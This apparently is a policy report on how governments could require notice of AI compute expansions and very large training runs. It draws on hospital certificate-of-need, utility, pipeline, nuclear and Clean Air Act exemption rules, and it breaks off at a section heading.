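Many studies compare states that have the laws with states that don't, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the law from other differences. Stronger designs follow states before and after a repeal, or compare neighboring areas on either side of a state border. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) review both kinds in *What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws?* The table gives four results from stronger designs.

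| Facilities | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatient surgery centers | Before and after six states repealed their laws, 1991–2019 | Over 40% more centers per person after repeal, and over 90% more in rural areas |
| MRI scanners | Counties on either side of state borders | 6.4 more scanners per million people on the unregulated side |
| Hospital beds | Before and after several states repealed their laws | No sign that repeal increased beds per person |
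| Nursing home beds | Before and after states suspended their laws during the COVID-19 pandemic | Little effect on capacity |

Sixteen of the studies in the review point to fewer competing facilities or programs under the laws, and four found no clear effect. So the laws seem to prevent some building, but it is much less clear that this building would have been wasteful.

Conover and Bailey (2020), in *Certificate of need laws*, tried to answer that question by putting a dollar value on the findings of 90 articles from before 2011. They estimated yearly benefits of $3.6 billion and costs of $3.9 billion. Costs were 8 percent higher than benefits, with a 90 percent range from 76 percent lower to more than three times as high. Their model gives a 54 percent chance that benefits exceed costs, but the average net benefit is negative because the losses in the bad outcomes are larger than the gains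 in the good ones.

Mitchell (2025), in *Certificate‐of‐Need laws in healthcare*, covers 128 papers with more than 450 tests and is far more confident, calling the evidence "overwhelming" that the laws do not achieve their purpose. Courtemanche and Garuccio, whose work the Kentucky Hospital Association funded, point out that one of Mitchell's earlier counts can support a milder conclusion. In that count, repeal improved matters in 51 percent of results and failed to in 49 percent.

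This disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. A state that already has such a law may reasonably want good evidence before repealing it. No government is known to have a duplication test for AI compute, so the burden is on anyone who proposes one. The hospital evidence is too weak to meet that burden.

### Four kinds of duplicate computing capacity

Kentucky's three meanings of duplication were written for power lines and water mains. In computing, the same words cover very different situations, including four that matter in different ways for large training runs.

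The most innocent reason for excess capacity is reliability. An operator may keep extra chips so that a job can continue when some of them fail. These chips exceed what the operator needs on an average day, but the service has to work on bad days too. Hospitals are again a warning against treating such reserves as unnecessary. According to the *Appendix of Certificate of Need (CON) Studies* from the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against certificate-of-need laws, a 1980 study by the economist Paul Joskow found that the laws reduced bed supply by about 6 percent and made hospitals more likely to turn patients away. Reserves are also usually too small to matter for training. A company using only a reserve of 1,000 H100s, running at 40 percent of peak, would need about eight years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

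A company that offers a popular model has to run many identical copies of it, often in several regions. Each copy serves different users. Under the 1963 standard, new capacity is duplication only if the existing sites have room for the additional users and can serve them well. Most of this capacity would therefore pass a duplication test. But the capacity can be very large, and developers such as Anthropic move chips between serving users and training. The chips' usefulness for a large training run depends on the links between them, which the legal test does not consider.

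In a third situation, a developer builds a cluster much like one that its rival already has. The rival's cluster is a substitute only if the rival has spare capacity and is willing to rent it out, though the two clusters may look redundant to an outsider either way. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceXAI, which develops competing models, but more often the rival needs its chips for itself. A strict duplication test would force a developer to explain why it couldn't rent from a competitor, and the competitor would have a strong incentive to claim that the developer could have.

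The 1952 court's preference for one large plant over two small ones is also a poor guide here. Suppose two rivals each have 50,000 H100s. A single cluster of 100,000 might be more efficient, but it could also complete a given training run in half the time. An official concerned about the size of the largest training run would prefer the two smaller clusters, even if they are less efficient.

Idle capacity is the most important of the four. Suppose a company owns 200,000 H100s and has no work for 60,000 of them. At 40 percent of peak, the time those 60,000 would need to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is

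10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (60,000 × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 4.2 million seconds,

or about 49 days. If the company could connect them to another 60,000 that it already uses for training, it could double the size of the run it completes in that time. The same finding of excess capacity could therefore describe a bad investment or an unused ability to train a very large model.

Chips that sit idle every night because users are asleep are less useful for a long training run than chips with no work for months. A yearly average of unused capacity would not show this difference.

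### China's warnings about building too much

China is now dealing with duplicate computing centers. In October 2026, President Xi Jinping visited Ulanqab, a computing hub in Inner Mongolia, and warned against blind competition and development that ignores local conditions. According to The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026), a commentary in Study Times, published by the Communist Party's Central Party School, applied the warning to computing centers in late November. Some local authorities had bought chips without properly assessing demand. Companies backed by local governments had built centers whose chips were too weak for current large models, while advanced computing capacity remained scarce.

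The rush extends to small places. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a plan by the coastal town of Shatian to spend 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) on a computing park on a barren island. Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan center, rated at 15,000 petaflops (1.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s). If that figure is for 16-bit numbers, it equals about 15,000 H100s. Running at 40 percent of peak, the center would need around 190 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or half that once it doubles in size as planned. Its designers intended it partly for training new AI models. If customers don't come, the county will have a financial problem, and also idle capacity that could be used for a large training run.

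Study Times also reported that 71.4 percent of the country's racks, the frames that hold servers, were occupied at the end of June. This is a useful measure of wasted buildings but a poor one of unused computing capacity, because empty racks contain no chips and the chips in occupied racks may be idle. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which The Korea Times also quotes, says older data centers are often unsuitable for AI servers and expensive to convert. Such a building is not an adequate substitute for a new AI data center under the 1963 Kentucky standard, so a country with many empty racks may still need to build new data centers.

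Data centers of little use separately might become more valuable if the Chinese government connects them. Interfax's *КНР за пять лет вложит $295 млрд в строительство национальной сети дата-центров*, a Russian summary of Bloomberg reporting, describes an early plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of computing hubs. Private companies' scattered sites would join it by 2028. Operators could use the network to find customers for idle chips, but running one training job across many sites is much harder, and the mixture of old and new chips would add to the difficulty.

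Chinese officials have more reason to worry about waste than American officials would with a private developer. Study Times warned that centers without enough business would put lasting pressure on local state-owned capital. Local governments already had 6.5 trillion yuan of hidden debt at the end of 2025, according to official figures. As with utility customers in Kentucky, the public pays when a project fails. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, has cited estimates of 4 trillion yuan in new computing-network investment between 2026 and 2030 and has urged projects to match demand. Study Times argued that markets should decide where the resources go.

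### Should officials decide how much compute is enough?

Supporters of a duplication test can point to three harms from redundant clusters. Companies waste money and materials on capacity that nobody uses. They also strain the electricity grid and can raise other customers' bills. Developers may also build mainly because their rivals are building, which leaves everyone with less time to make new models safe. A regulator who could refuse redundant clusters might slow this competition, which no company can safely do alone.

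The argument about racing is the most serious, but a duplication test would probably do little to prevent it. A company building the largest cluster would pass easily, because no existing cluster is an adequate substitute, while a company building a smaller one to catch up would be more likely to fail. The medical arms race is also a discouraging precedent. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that studies generally found such a race before the mid-1980s, and that later evidence points to efficiency gains from competition. The change came after Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, stopped basing hospital payments on costs and private insurers became stricter. Changing the incentive to build seems to have mattered more than judging each project.

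Electricity regulators can address grid strain more directly through contract rules like Idaho's, without deciding whether another AI cluster is needed. Wasted private money is mainly a problem for investors. Where taxpayers pay, as in much of China's local building, the funding agency can ask about existing capacity before it approves the money.

The main danger on the other side is that the test would protect established companies. Hospitals in most states with these laws can oppose a competitor's application, a power that critics call the "competitor's veto". Courtemanche and Garuccio describe a study of 262 Kentucky applications from January 2019 to May 2023. Among those that went through full review, the state refused 57 percent of the opposed applications and 16 percent of the others. Opposed applications took about ten months, compared with a little over five for the others. Opponents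 may have picked the weakest or most complicated applications, so their opposition did not necessarily cause the whole difference. Even so, a company with a large cluster would have a strong incentive to oppose a competitor's application.

A government could reduce this danger by keeping competitors out of the proceedings, as a few states do for hospitals. But officials would still need to know how much suitable capacity competitors have, and whether they would rent it out, to judge duplication. The best source of that information is the competitors themselves, who have an interest in the answer.

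Officials would also have to forecast demand for computing, which even the companies in the industry do badly. A utility regulator can at least start from a defined territory, a list of customers and years of consumption data. Demand for computing comes from all over the world and can change with a single new model. A more modest approach is to ask about the present, because a company can report how many of its chips were idle last month much more reliably than it can predict how many it will need in three years.

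For these reasons, duplication should not be part of a reporting trigger. A company must be able to tell from its own records whether it has to report, and it usually doesn't know how much capacity its rivals have left unused. The government also couldn't tell from a finding of duplication whether to worry, since reserve chips and an idle training cluster could both count as excess. A drafter who copied Kentucky's exemption with its condition on wasteful duplication would introduce the same uncertainty.

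The question about idle capacity is the part of the test worth keeping. Once a project's cost or scale has triggered a notice, the agency could ask the company how much of its existing capacity has been unused for more than a month, and whether those chips could work with the new ones on a single job. The company could answer in a few lines, without forecasting demand or naming a rival. The full test, which includes a review of alternatives, should apply only to projects that taxpayers or captive utility customers would have to pay for if the expected demand never came.

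## Exempting routine expansions and replacements

Reporting rules need an exemption for routine projects, because some will exceed a cost or scale threshold. Operators rebuild after storms, and they replace failed chips and equipment that has become too expensive to run. Faulty GPUs interrupted Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B well over 100 times in 54 days, and an aggregation rule could in principle add such repairs together until they looked like an expansion.

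American regulators have written at least four kinds of exemption for routine work: for replacements that match the original, projects below a cost limit, changes that pass the company's own assessment, and work that is "routine" in some undefined sense. Nobody wrote these rules for AI chips, so applying them to compute again relies on analogy.

### Rebuilding in "like size and kind"

On 16 May 2025, tornadoes in Kentucky destroyed the headquarters of an electric cooperative with about 52,000 members and damaged a water district's tower and chlorine pump house. Both utilities asked whether they needed certificates to rebuild. In two orders that June, the Kentucky Public Service Commission told them they did not, although such work would normally require one. It answered the cooperative in four days and the water district in 12.

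Under the orders, each utility must rebuild in "like size and kind". If it decides to change the project materially, it must return to the Commission, which may then require a certificate after all. The utility must report its spending and the sources of the money every 45 days, and file the total cost within 60 days of substantially finishing. The Commission asks for monthly progress reports in its discussion, but for reports every 45 days in the binding paragraphs at the end of both orders.

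The exemption was easy to grant because customers faced little financial risk. The cooperative expected its insurer to pay, and the water district expected the money to come from its insurer or the federal disaster agency. The Kentucky Public Service Commission also wrote that nobody should cite its finding as precedent. The commission did have its own model, a 2022 emergency regulation that let gas, water and sewer utilities repair flood damage without certificates for up to 270 days. The state expected the regulation to speed up repairs by several weeks.

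A like-for-like exemption depends on a record of what is being replaced. The cooperative's application said the new building would stand in the same place but gave no details of its size. But the Commission had approved the old headquarters about ten years earlier and still had its specifications. An agency that oversees AI compute would have no such record for data centers built before the rule. Companies would first have to report their existing capacity so that the agency could tell whether a replacement matched it.

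"Size and kind" is also a loose standard. It works for water towers because towers of the same size hold the same amount of water. Federal rules for gas pipelines are more exact. eCFR's *Statements of General Policy and Interpretations Under the Natural Gas Act*, in the online edition of US federal regulations, exempts the replacement of worn-out or obsolete equipment if the new equipment has a "substantially equivalent designed delivery capacity" and stays on the same site. The company must usually give 30 days' notice, but if the project is cheap enough, it can list the replacement in an annual report instead. A rule for AI could similarly compare the computing power of the old and new equipment.

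### Advance permission below a cost limit

FERC, the federal energy regulator, has given pipeline companies advance permission for small projects since 1982. A company applies once for a "blanket certificate", which then covers eligible projects for as long as the company follows the conditions. eCFR's *Interstate Pipeline Blanket Certificates and Authorization Under Section 7* sets two cost limits:

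- Up to $14.5 million, the company can build without further approval. It lists the project in an annual report that a senior official signs under oath.
- Between $14.5 million and $41.1 million, it must give notice first. Anyone can protest within 60 days, and a protest that the parties can't settle in a further 30 days turns the notice into an application for a full certificate.

These limits are likely to rise. FERC's *Revisions to the Blanket Certificate Program* (2026) proposes increasing them to $30 million and $86 million, because pipeline construction costs have roughly tripled since 2006 while the limits have gone up by only about half. A temporary waiver already lets companies use the notice procedure for projects of up to $61.65 million, and FERC (2026) has extended the waiver to May 2028.

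Under FERC's pipeline rules, a company "shall not segment projects" to stay below a limit. This ban is worth copying, but it would be weaker for data centers than for pipelines. FERC defines a project as a unit of construction that is "used and useful upon completion". Half a pipeline between two towns is useless, so dividing it is obviously artificial. A hall full of AI chips is useful as soon as it has power, even if the company plans ten more, so each phase of Colossus 2 could count as a separate project under that definition. The ban also applies only when a company divides a project in order to meet the limit, and an official may find it hard to prove why a company built in stages.

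The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, proposed a stronger safeguard. Because a company can build any number of small projects, the group wanted to limit their combined cost over a rolling three-year period to $60 million or 3 percent of the company's net plant, whichever is higher. FERC declined, reasoning that the limit would restrict the program unnecessarily and that the ban already dealt with splitting. That position is reasonable for pipelines, because projects in the group's own sample cost an average of about $3.3 million in 2024, so a company would need about 18 of them in three years to reach $60 million. But it is a poor answer for AI companies, whose separate and genuine projects can add up to a very large expansion, as South Central Bell's did.

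FERC also looks at why a company replaces equipment. A replacement can qualify if it incidentally increases the capacity of a main pipeline, but not if extra capacity is its primary purpose. For compute, the size of the increase is a better test than the purpose, because a company that installs faster chips will nearly always have a reason other than extra capacity, such as lower electricity costs or fewer failures.

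#### A version based on capacity

In October 2026, FERC proposed a similar program for plants that handle liquefied natural gas. The agency left out cost limits because it considered cost a poor guide to a project's effects. According to *FERC Proposes A Blanket Authorization Program For LNG Plants* (2026), by Baker Botts, a law firm that represents the industry in the matter, the proposal sorts projects by capacity and location. A replacement that keeps the plant within its authorized capacity, site and design limits would need no advance notice to FERC. A change that increases capacity on the same site would need 60 days' notice. New units on adjacent land would need 90 days' notice and could permanently occupy no more than 25 acres.

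This is the closest existing model for a chip replacement, which also increases a site's capacity without changing the site. FERC refused to authorize such increases automatically, even when they come from efficiencies a company discovers during construction, because higher throughput can create new hazards. Commissioner Judy Chang asked whether the agency should also limit the number of expansions beyond the original site or require a minimum interval between them.

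FERC refused to create such a program for gas plants in the 1980s and again in 2006 because it did not consider work at these plants routine. According to Mondaq's *FERC Hits The Gas* (2026), it reversed its position after reviewing more than 100 applications. An agency new to AI compute could likewise start with a narrow exemption and widen it once the reports show which projects never raise questions.

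### Letting companies assess their own changes

Nuclear power plant operators make many small changes to their plants and decide for themselves which ones need approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, an operator can make a change without approval if it does not alter the technical specifications in the plant's license and meets none of eight criteria. Four of the criteria cover changes that would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the likelihood or the consequences of an accident or an equipment malfunction. Two cover changes that could lead to a new type of accident or a malfunction with a different result. The others concern the barriers that contain radioactive material and the methods the operator used in its safety analysis.

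The operator must write down why the change doesn't need approval and keep records of changes to the plant until its license ends. It must also send the NRC a summary of its changes at least every two years. The NRC therefore learns about changes it didn't have to approve and can examine the reasoning later.

The previous version of the rule required an operator to get approval for any change that involved an "unreviewed safety question" (Federal Register, 1999). Read literally, that included any change that increased the probability of an accident, however slightly. NRC staff set out to clarify when a change needed evaluation or approval (Travers, 1999, *Plans for Final Rule*). The new wording, "more than a minimal increase", allows for trivial changes, though it doesn't set a numerical threshold.

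An AI company could similarly assess its own expansions, and would know more than any official about some points. It could record whether the new chips can run a single job together with its existing ones, whether they increase the largest training run it could complete in 90 days, and whether another developer will control them. The agency would read the assessment only if it had a reason to.

But the nuclear rule relies on things that AI regulation lacks. Every plant has a detailed safety analysis to compare the change with, and the NRC stations inspectors at operating plants. Even there, small increases could accumulate, because the operator compares each change with a safety analysis that already includes the earlier ones. For compute, companies should self-assess only questions with a measurable answer, such as how much computing power they are adding. If they had to judge whether the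 addition was dangerous, most would presumably say no.

### Leaving "routine" undefined

The Clean Air Act shows what can happen when regulators don't define an exemption. The owner of a large factory or power plant needs a permit, and usually has to install modern pollution controls, before making a modification that significantly increases emissions. Although the Act's definition of a modification begins with "any physical change", the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempted "routine maintenance, repair and replacement" in its regulations without defining the phrase. Many old coal plants could run without modern controls until their owners modified them, so the owners had a strong incentive to call their work routine.

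In 1990 a federal appeals court agreed with the EPA that Wisconsin Electric Power's plan to rebuild an aging coal plant was not routine. The agency had considered the nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost of the work. Those factors are sensible, but an owner couldn't use them to calculate whether a project was routine before starting it. In 1999 the government sued seven electric utilities over work, some of it done more than ten years earlier.

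The courts then disagreed about what to compare the work with. In August 2003 a federal court in Ohio asked whether the projects were routine for the particular generating unit and found that 11 of them were not. In the same month a federal court in North Carolina held that the work should be compared with practice across the industry. A major repair might happen once in the life of any one unit but every year somewhere in the industry, so the choice of comparison could decide a case. The same question would arise for AI chips, because replacing every chip in a building is rare for that building but common among large cloud companies.

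The EPA tried to settle the matter that year with a rule based on cost. Replacing a part with an identical or functionally equivalent one would be routine if it cost no more than 20 percent of the replacement value of the whole production unit, did not change the unit's basic design parameters, and kept the unit within its emission limits. The rule never took effect. A federal appeals court in Washington suspended it in December 2003 and struck it down in 2006, in *New York v. EPA*. The court reasoned that Congress had written "any physical change", so the agency could not exempt changes that increased emissions just because they were cheap.

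The legislature should write the exemption into the statute, or clearly allow the agency to create one, because the agency may be unable to add it later. A percentage of replacement cost would also be a bad measure for AI, even if it were legal. Twenty percent of Colossus 2's estimated cost by June 2026 is about $7.2 billion. At the site's average cost, this would buy more than 220,000 H100-equivalents, over twice the capacity of the clusters that companies had to report under Biden's executive order.

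The condition about design parameters wouldn't have helped much. A power plant's owner could meet it by keeping the maximum fuel input constant. The equivalent for a data center is its electricity supply, which can stay constant while its computing power grows.

A later dispute concerned what counts as an increase. Duke Energy had replaced boiler parts so that its plants could run for more hours a day, and argued that its emissions per hour had not gone up. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the EPA could use annual emissions instead of the hourly rate. Computing can also be measured as a rate or as an annual total. Better cooling or more reliable links might let a cluster complete more work in a year without raising its peak FLOP/s. An exemption based on capacity would rightly apply to such repairs, and a separate duty to report large training runs would cover the additional work.

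### Faster chips on the same power

Replacing AI chips often substantially changes a data center's computing capacity, whereas replacing a pump or a steam pipe usually leaves a plant's capacity much the same. The table compares three generations of Nvidia chips in a data center with a fixed supply of 50 megawatts. As in the earlier conversions, each chip uses twice its rated power and training achieves 40 percent of the chip's peak speed. The A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and a rated power of 400 watts.

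| Chip | Number of chips | Peak FLOP/s | Time to complete 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 62,500 | 2.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 148 days |
| H100, 16-bit | 35,700 | 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 82 days |
| B200, 16-bit | 25,000 | 5.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 51 days |
| B200, 8-bit | 25,000 | 1.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 26 days |

The gain from replacing one chip with another at constant power is

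(new speed ÷ old speed) × (old power per chip ÷ new power per chip).

For a change from H100s to B200s, this is (2,250 ÷ 989) × (1.4 ÷ 2) ≈ 1.6. A change from A100s to B200s gives about 2.9. The A100 has no 8-bit format suited to training, so an owner who also moved from 16-bit to 8-bit training would gain a factor of nearly six. The number of chips falls by 60 percent while electricity use stays the same, so an official who tracked only one of these measures would miss the increase in computing power.

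New construction is much easier to detect from power records than chip replacement is. By Epoch AI's estimates, computing capacity and IT power at Colossus 2 both grew about fourfold between October 2025 and June 2026, while capacity per megawatt rose by only about 1 percent. Power records would therefore have revealed nearly all of that growth. If the owner later replaced every chip and increased capacity by another factor of 1.6 without using more power, the site would add about 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly six and a half times the cluster threshold in Biden's order.

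It isn't clear how often companies will replace the chips in existing data centers. New chips often need denser racks and liquid cooling, which an old building may not be able to support without expensive work. While computing capacity is scarce, companies also have good reason to keep old chips running. But a company that has to wait years for a larger grid connection can get more computing from the power it already has by replacing chips. There seems to be no public count of the capacity that companies have added this way.

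The next table applies the existing kinds of exemption to replacing H100s with B200s at the 50-megawatt site. At Colossus 2's average cost, a whole new site with the same computing power would cost about $1.8 billion. Chips and servers usually make up most of that cost, so the replacement would probably cost around $1 billion or more.

| Exemption | Would the replacement be exempt? |
|---|---|
| Like size and kind | Arguably, because the building stays the same and the number of chips falls |
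| Equivalent capacity | No, if the rule measures capacity in computing power |
| Cost below $86 million | No as a single project, but possibly in many small stages |
| Self-assessment | It depends on the criteria |
| Cost below 20 percent of replacement value, with constant power | Yes, if the owner replaces a tenth of the chips at a time |

### Writing the exemption in computing power

Only the test of equivalent capacity reliably separates a repair from an expansion, so a rule for AI should define "routine" by how much computing power a project adds. The limit should be a fixed amount, because a limit set as a share of spending or existing capacity would exempt the largest builders.

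The limit also needs to apply to the total added over a period, as it does for sites built in phases. Suppose the limit is 10,000 H100-equivalents and the owner of the 50-megawatt site replaces its chips in four stages, three months apart, adding about 5,300 H100-equivalents each time and about 21,200 in all. Each stage would be exempt on its own, but a limit on the total for the previous three years would require a report at the second stage, when the total reaches about 10,600. Three years is long enough to cover most staged replacements. A company could still grow slowly below the limit, but 10,000 H100-equivalents every three years is very little compared with what the largest developers are building.

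The wording could be as follows, with the numbers only as examples:

A company may add or replace AI chips without filing a report if the net increase in computing power at the site, plus all other exempt increases there in the previous 36 months, is less than 10,000 H100-equivalents. If computing power increases at all, the company must file a notice within 30 days of switching on the new chips. The notice must give the model and number of the chips added and removed, and say where the removed chips went.

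Under this wording, a company could replace failed chips with the same model as often as it liked without filing anything. An upgrade would require a notice of a few lines, which the agency would use to update its record of the site and judge the next replacement against the right baseline. In Kentucky, the old certificate for the cooperative's headquarters served the same purpose.

The question about removed chips matters because the chips may still work. If the company in the example moves its 35,700 H100s to another building, its total capacity grows by about 56,900 H100-equivalents, not 21,200. The second building would normally need its own report, but the company could avoid that by spreading the old chips over four sites with about 8,900 each. An annual list of all exempt projects, which a senior official would sign under oath as in the pipeline program, would show the agency the company's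 total. If that total were large, the agency could ask whether the sites should count as linked.

Emergencies need a little more flexibility. FERC lets a pipeline company install a temporary compressor while it repairs a permanent one, as long as the temporary compressor doesn't increase service beyond the original level. An AI company that loses a building to fire or a storm could likewise rent or install replacement capacity immediately, up to the amount it had lost. It would give notice afterward, and the exemption would end when the original site was working again, so that the company couldn't use it to keep both.

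The largest companies would often exceed the limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents with ordinary upgrades, since that was less than 1 percent of Colossus 2's capacity in June 2026. But the agency wants to know about upgrades that add so much computing power. It should revise the limit on the same schedule as the main threshold.

### Capacity that only serves users

Companies may also ask for an exemption for chips used only to run finished models. The request seems reasonable at first, because a developer with a popular model needs more chips as it gains customers, and an agency worried about dangerous training runs has little interest in most of those chips. Without an exemption, a company with many users and modest research plans might file more reports than a less popular competitor training a much larger model.

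The difficulty is that a company can usually train models on the same chips. Suppose that 100,000 H100s serve users during the day and are free for eight hours each night. At 40 percent of their peak, they could complete

100,000 × 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4 × 28,800 seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

in one night, and would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 88 nights. This assumes that fast links connect the chips and ignores the time it takes to stop and restart the job. Even so, the company could say truthfully that it had built the site to serve users. Anthropic already treats its computing capacity as one shared resource.

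Modern training methods make it even harder to distinguish training a model from running it for users. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make good answers more likely. Producing the answers can take a large share of the computing, and it is technically almost the same work as answering users. It also doesn't require fast links between all the machines, so a site that could never train a large model by itself could still do a substantial part of the training.

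An exemption could instead depend on the hardware. Some chips, such as those of the American company Groq, are built for running models and are poorly suited to training them. Groups of servers connected only by slow links are also of limited use for the parts of training that require constant communication. An inspector can check a chip's data sheet or a network's layout far more easily than a company's intentions. But operators can replace network equipment, and chips built for running models can still produce answers for reinforcement learning. A hardware test is therefore better than a promise about use, but it isn't reliable enough to justify a full exemption.

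Serving users may also pose risks. BIS designed its November 2026 rule on remote access to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, so its exemption for recommender systems is narrow. A government worried about large numbers of AI agents carrying out cyberattacks, for example, would want to know about serving capacity even if it were never used for training.

It would be better to reduce the paperwork for serving capacity but still require a basic notice. The company would report the site and its computing power, as it would for any other expansion. If it declared that it would not use the chips for any part of training, including reinforcement learning, the agency would skip its further questions. The company would keep records of how it used the chips, as nuclear operators keep their written evaluations, and the agency could inspect a sample. Before using the chips for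 training, the company would have to withdraw the declaration and answer the remaining questions.

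## Making sure the largest training runs are covered

A developer can comply with a rule on reporting compute expansions and still carry out a very large training run without officials knowing, because it may already have enough capacity. The remedy is a separate reporting duty that is triggered by the amount of compute used to train a model and is unaffected by any exemption for expansions. The EU has a trigger of this kind. California and New York also measure training compute, but mainly to decide which companies must publish safety documents.

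### How a large run can escape

Suppose a developer reported a site with 200,000 H100s two years ago and has used it ever since to serve customers. If it now uses every chip for one 90-day training run at 40 percent of peak speed, the run will reach about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is 16 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The developer would not have to report this change unless it had declared that the site would only serve users, because it has not bought or rented anything new.

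Rented chips create a different gap. At the same efficiency, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs

70 million × $2 = $140 million,

which is far below a spending threshold of $1 billion. A scale test would probably cover the rental, because the developer would need 50,000 H100s for about two months. But the operator adds no chips when one tenant replaces another, and an operator abroad may have no duty to file. The agency would then depend on the developer's own report.

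Routine additions can also add up. Suppose a rule exempts additions of less than 10,000 H100-equivalents per site, and a company adds 9,500 at each of 20 sites. If the company can use all the sites for one training run, the new chips alone could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 15 days. An annual list of exempt projects would show the total, but perhaps only months after the run had ended.

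### Writing the trigger

A short clause could close all three gaps. The threshold here is only an example:

A developer must notify the agency before starting any training that it expects will bring a model's cumulative training compute above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If it learns later that a model will pass this amount, it must notify the agency within 14 days. These rules apply regardless of who owns the chips or where they are, and even if a compute expansion is exempt from reporting.

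The word "cumulative" matters because developers train models in stages. A developer might use 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, and later add 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP passes the threshold, though neither stage does alone. The European Commission similarly treats a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run, and the provider's later work as part of the same model, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

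The 14-day deadline also comes from the EU. Providers there must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or reasonably foreseeing that they will, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The duty can therefore arise before training begins. The Commission's reason is that a large run takes "considerable planning", including reserving compute in advance, as quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Records of that planning would also help an agency check when a developer first expected to pass the threshold.

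The developer should have to report a training run because it knows the run's size, and operators usually don't. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that companies that only host or deploy other developers' models are not "frontier developers" under New York's law. But operators' capacity reports can serve as a check. If a developer controlled enough chips to perform 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in three months and reported no large run, the agency could ask how it used the chips.

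*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a more intrusive check, in which an auditor would send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in the largest data centers. A chip that failed to reply in time might be working on an undeclared run. The auditor would learn only whether a chip was busy, and chips serving customers are busy too, so the check would work best on capacity that a company had reported as idle.

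### The thresholds and how their conditions combine

Most laws and proposals combine a compute threshold with other conditions. The table compares six of them.

| Law or proposal | Training compute | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, highest-risk class | Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | None, and the Commission can also designate smaller models |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | None for basic duties; yearly revenue above $500 million for full duties |
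| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | AI revenue above $500 million a year, *or* AI research and development spending above $1 billion a year |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Computing cost of at least $100 million |
| Michigan's H.B. 4668, proposed | None | Over $5 million of computing for the model, *and* over $100 million for all the developer's models in 12 months |

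Under the European Union's *Article 51*, a model belongs to the highest-risk class if either it has "high impact capabilities" or the Commission decides that it has an equivalent impact. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the phrase as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has such capabilities. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, but it must notify the Commission either way. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

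California has two tiers of requirements for frontier developers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or has started to train one and intends to use that much, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and publish a basic transparency report when they release such a model. Only "large" frontier developers must publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

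Under SB 53, developers who reach only the compute threshold have lighter duties than those who also pass the revenue threshold, according to the official analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, leaves out this lower tier and describes SB 53 as covering only models whose developers pass the revenue threshold.

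New York's law uses the same two thresholds and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) gives every frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical incident, but its penalty clause covers only large ones. The act also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research, whatever the size of the run. A drafter who wanted to cover every very large run would have to leave that exemption out, at least for the notice.

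Neither state requires a developer to announce a particular training run. New York comes closest, because a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops a frontier model there. But the statement only identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the company renews it only every two years or after a material change. Neither state requires a developer to publish a transparency report on a very large model that it trains but never releases. Large frontier developers must still submit summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

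Anthropic's (2026) framework would require much more of the companies it covers, including outside evaluation and a public risk report every six months, but it likewise wouldn't require notice before a run starts. It applies to developers that meet both a compute condition and a size condition, based on either revenue or research spending. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the scope more broadly in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which calls for mandatory testing of "models above a threshold of compute" and doesn't mention the developer's size. He argues that disclosure was enough while the risks were unclear, but that the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview has made binding rules necessary.

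### A very large run by a company with little revenue

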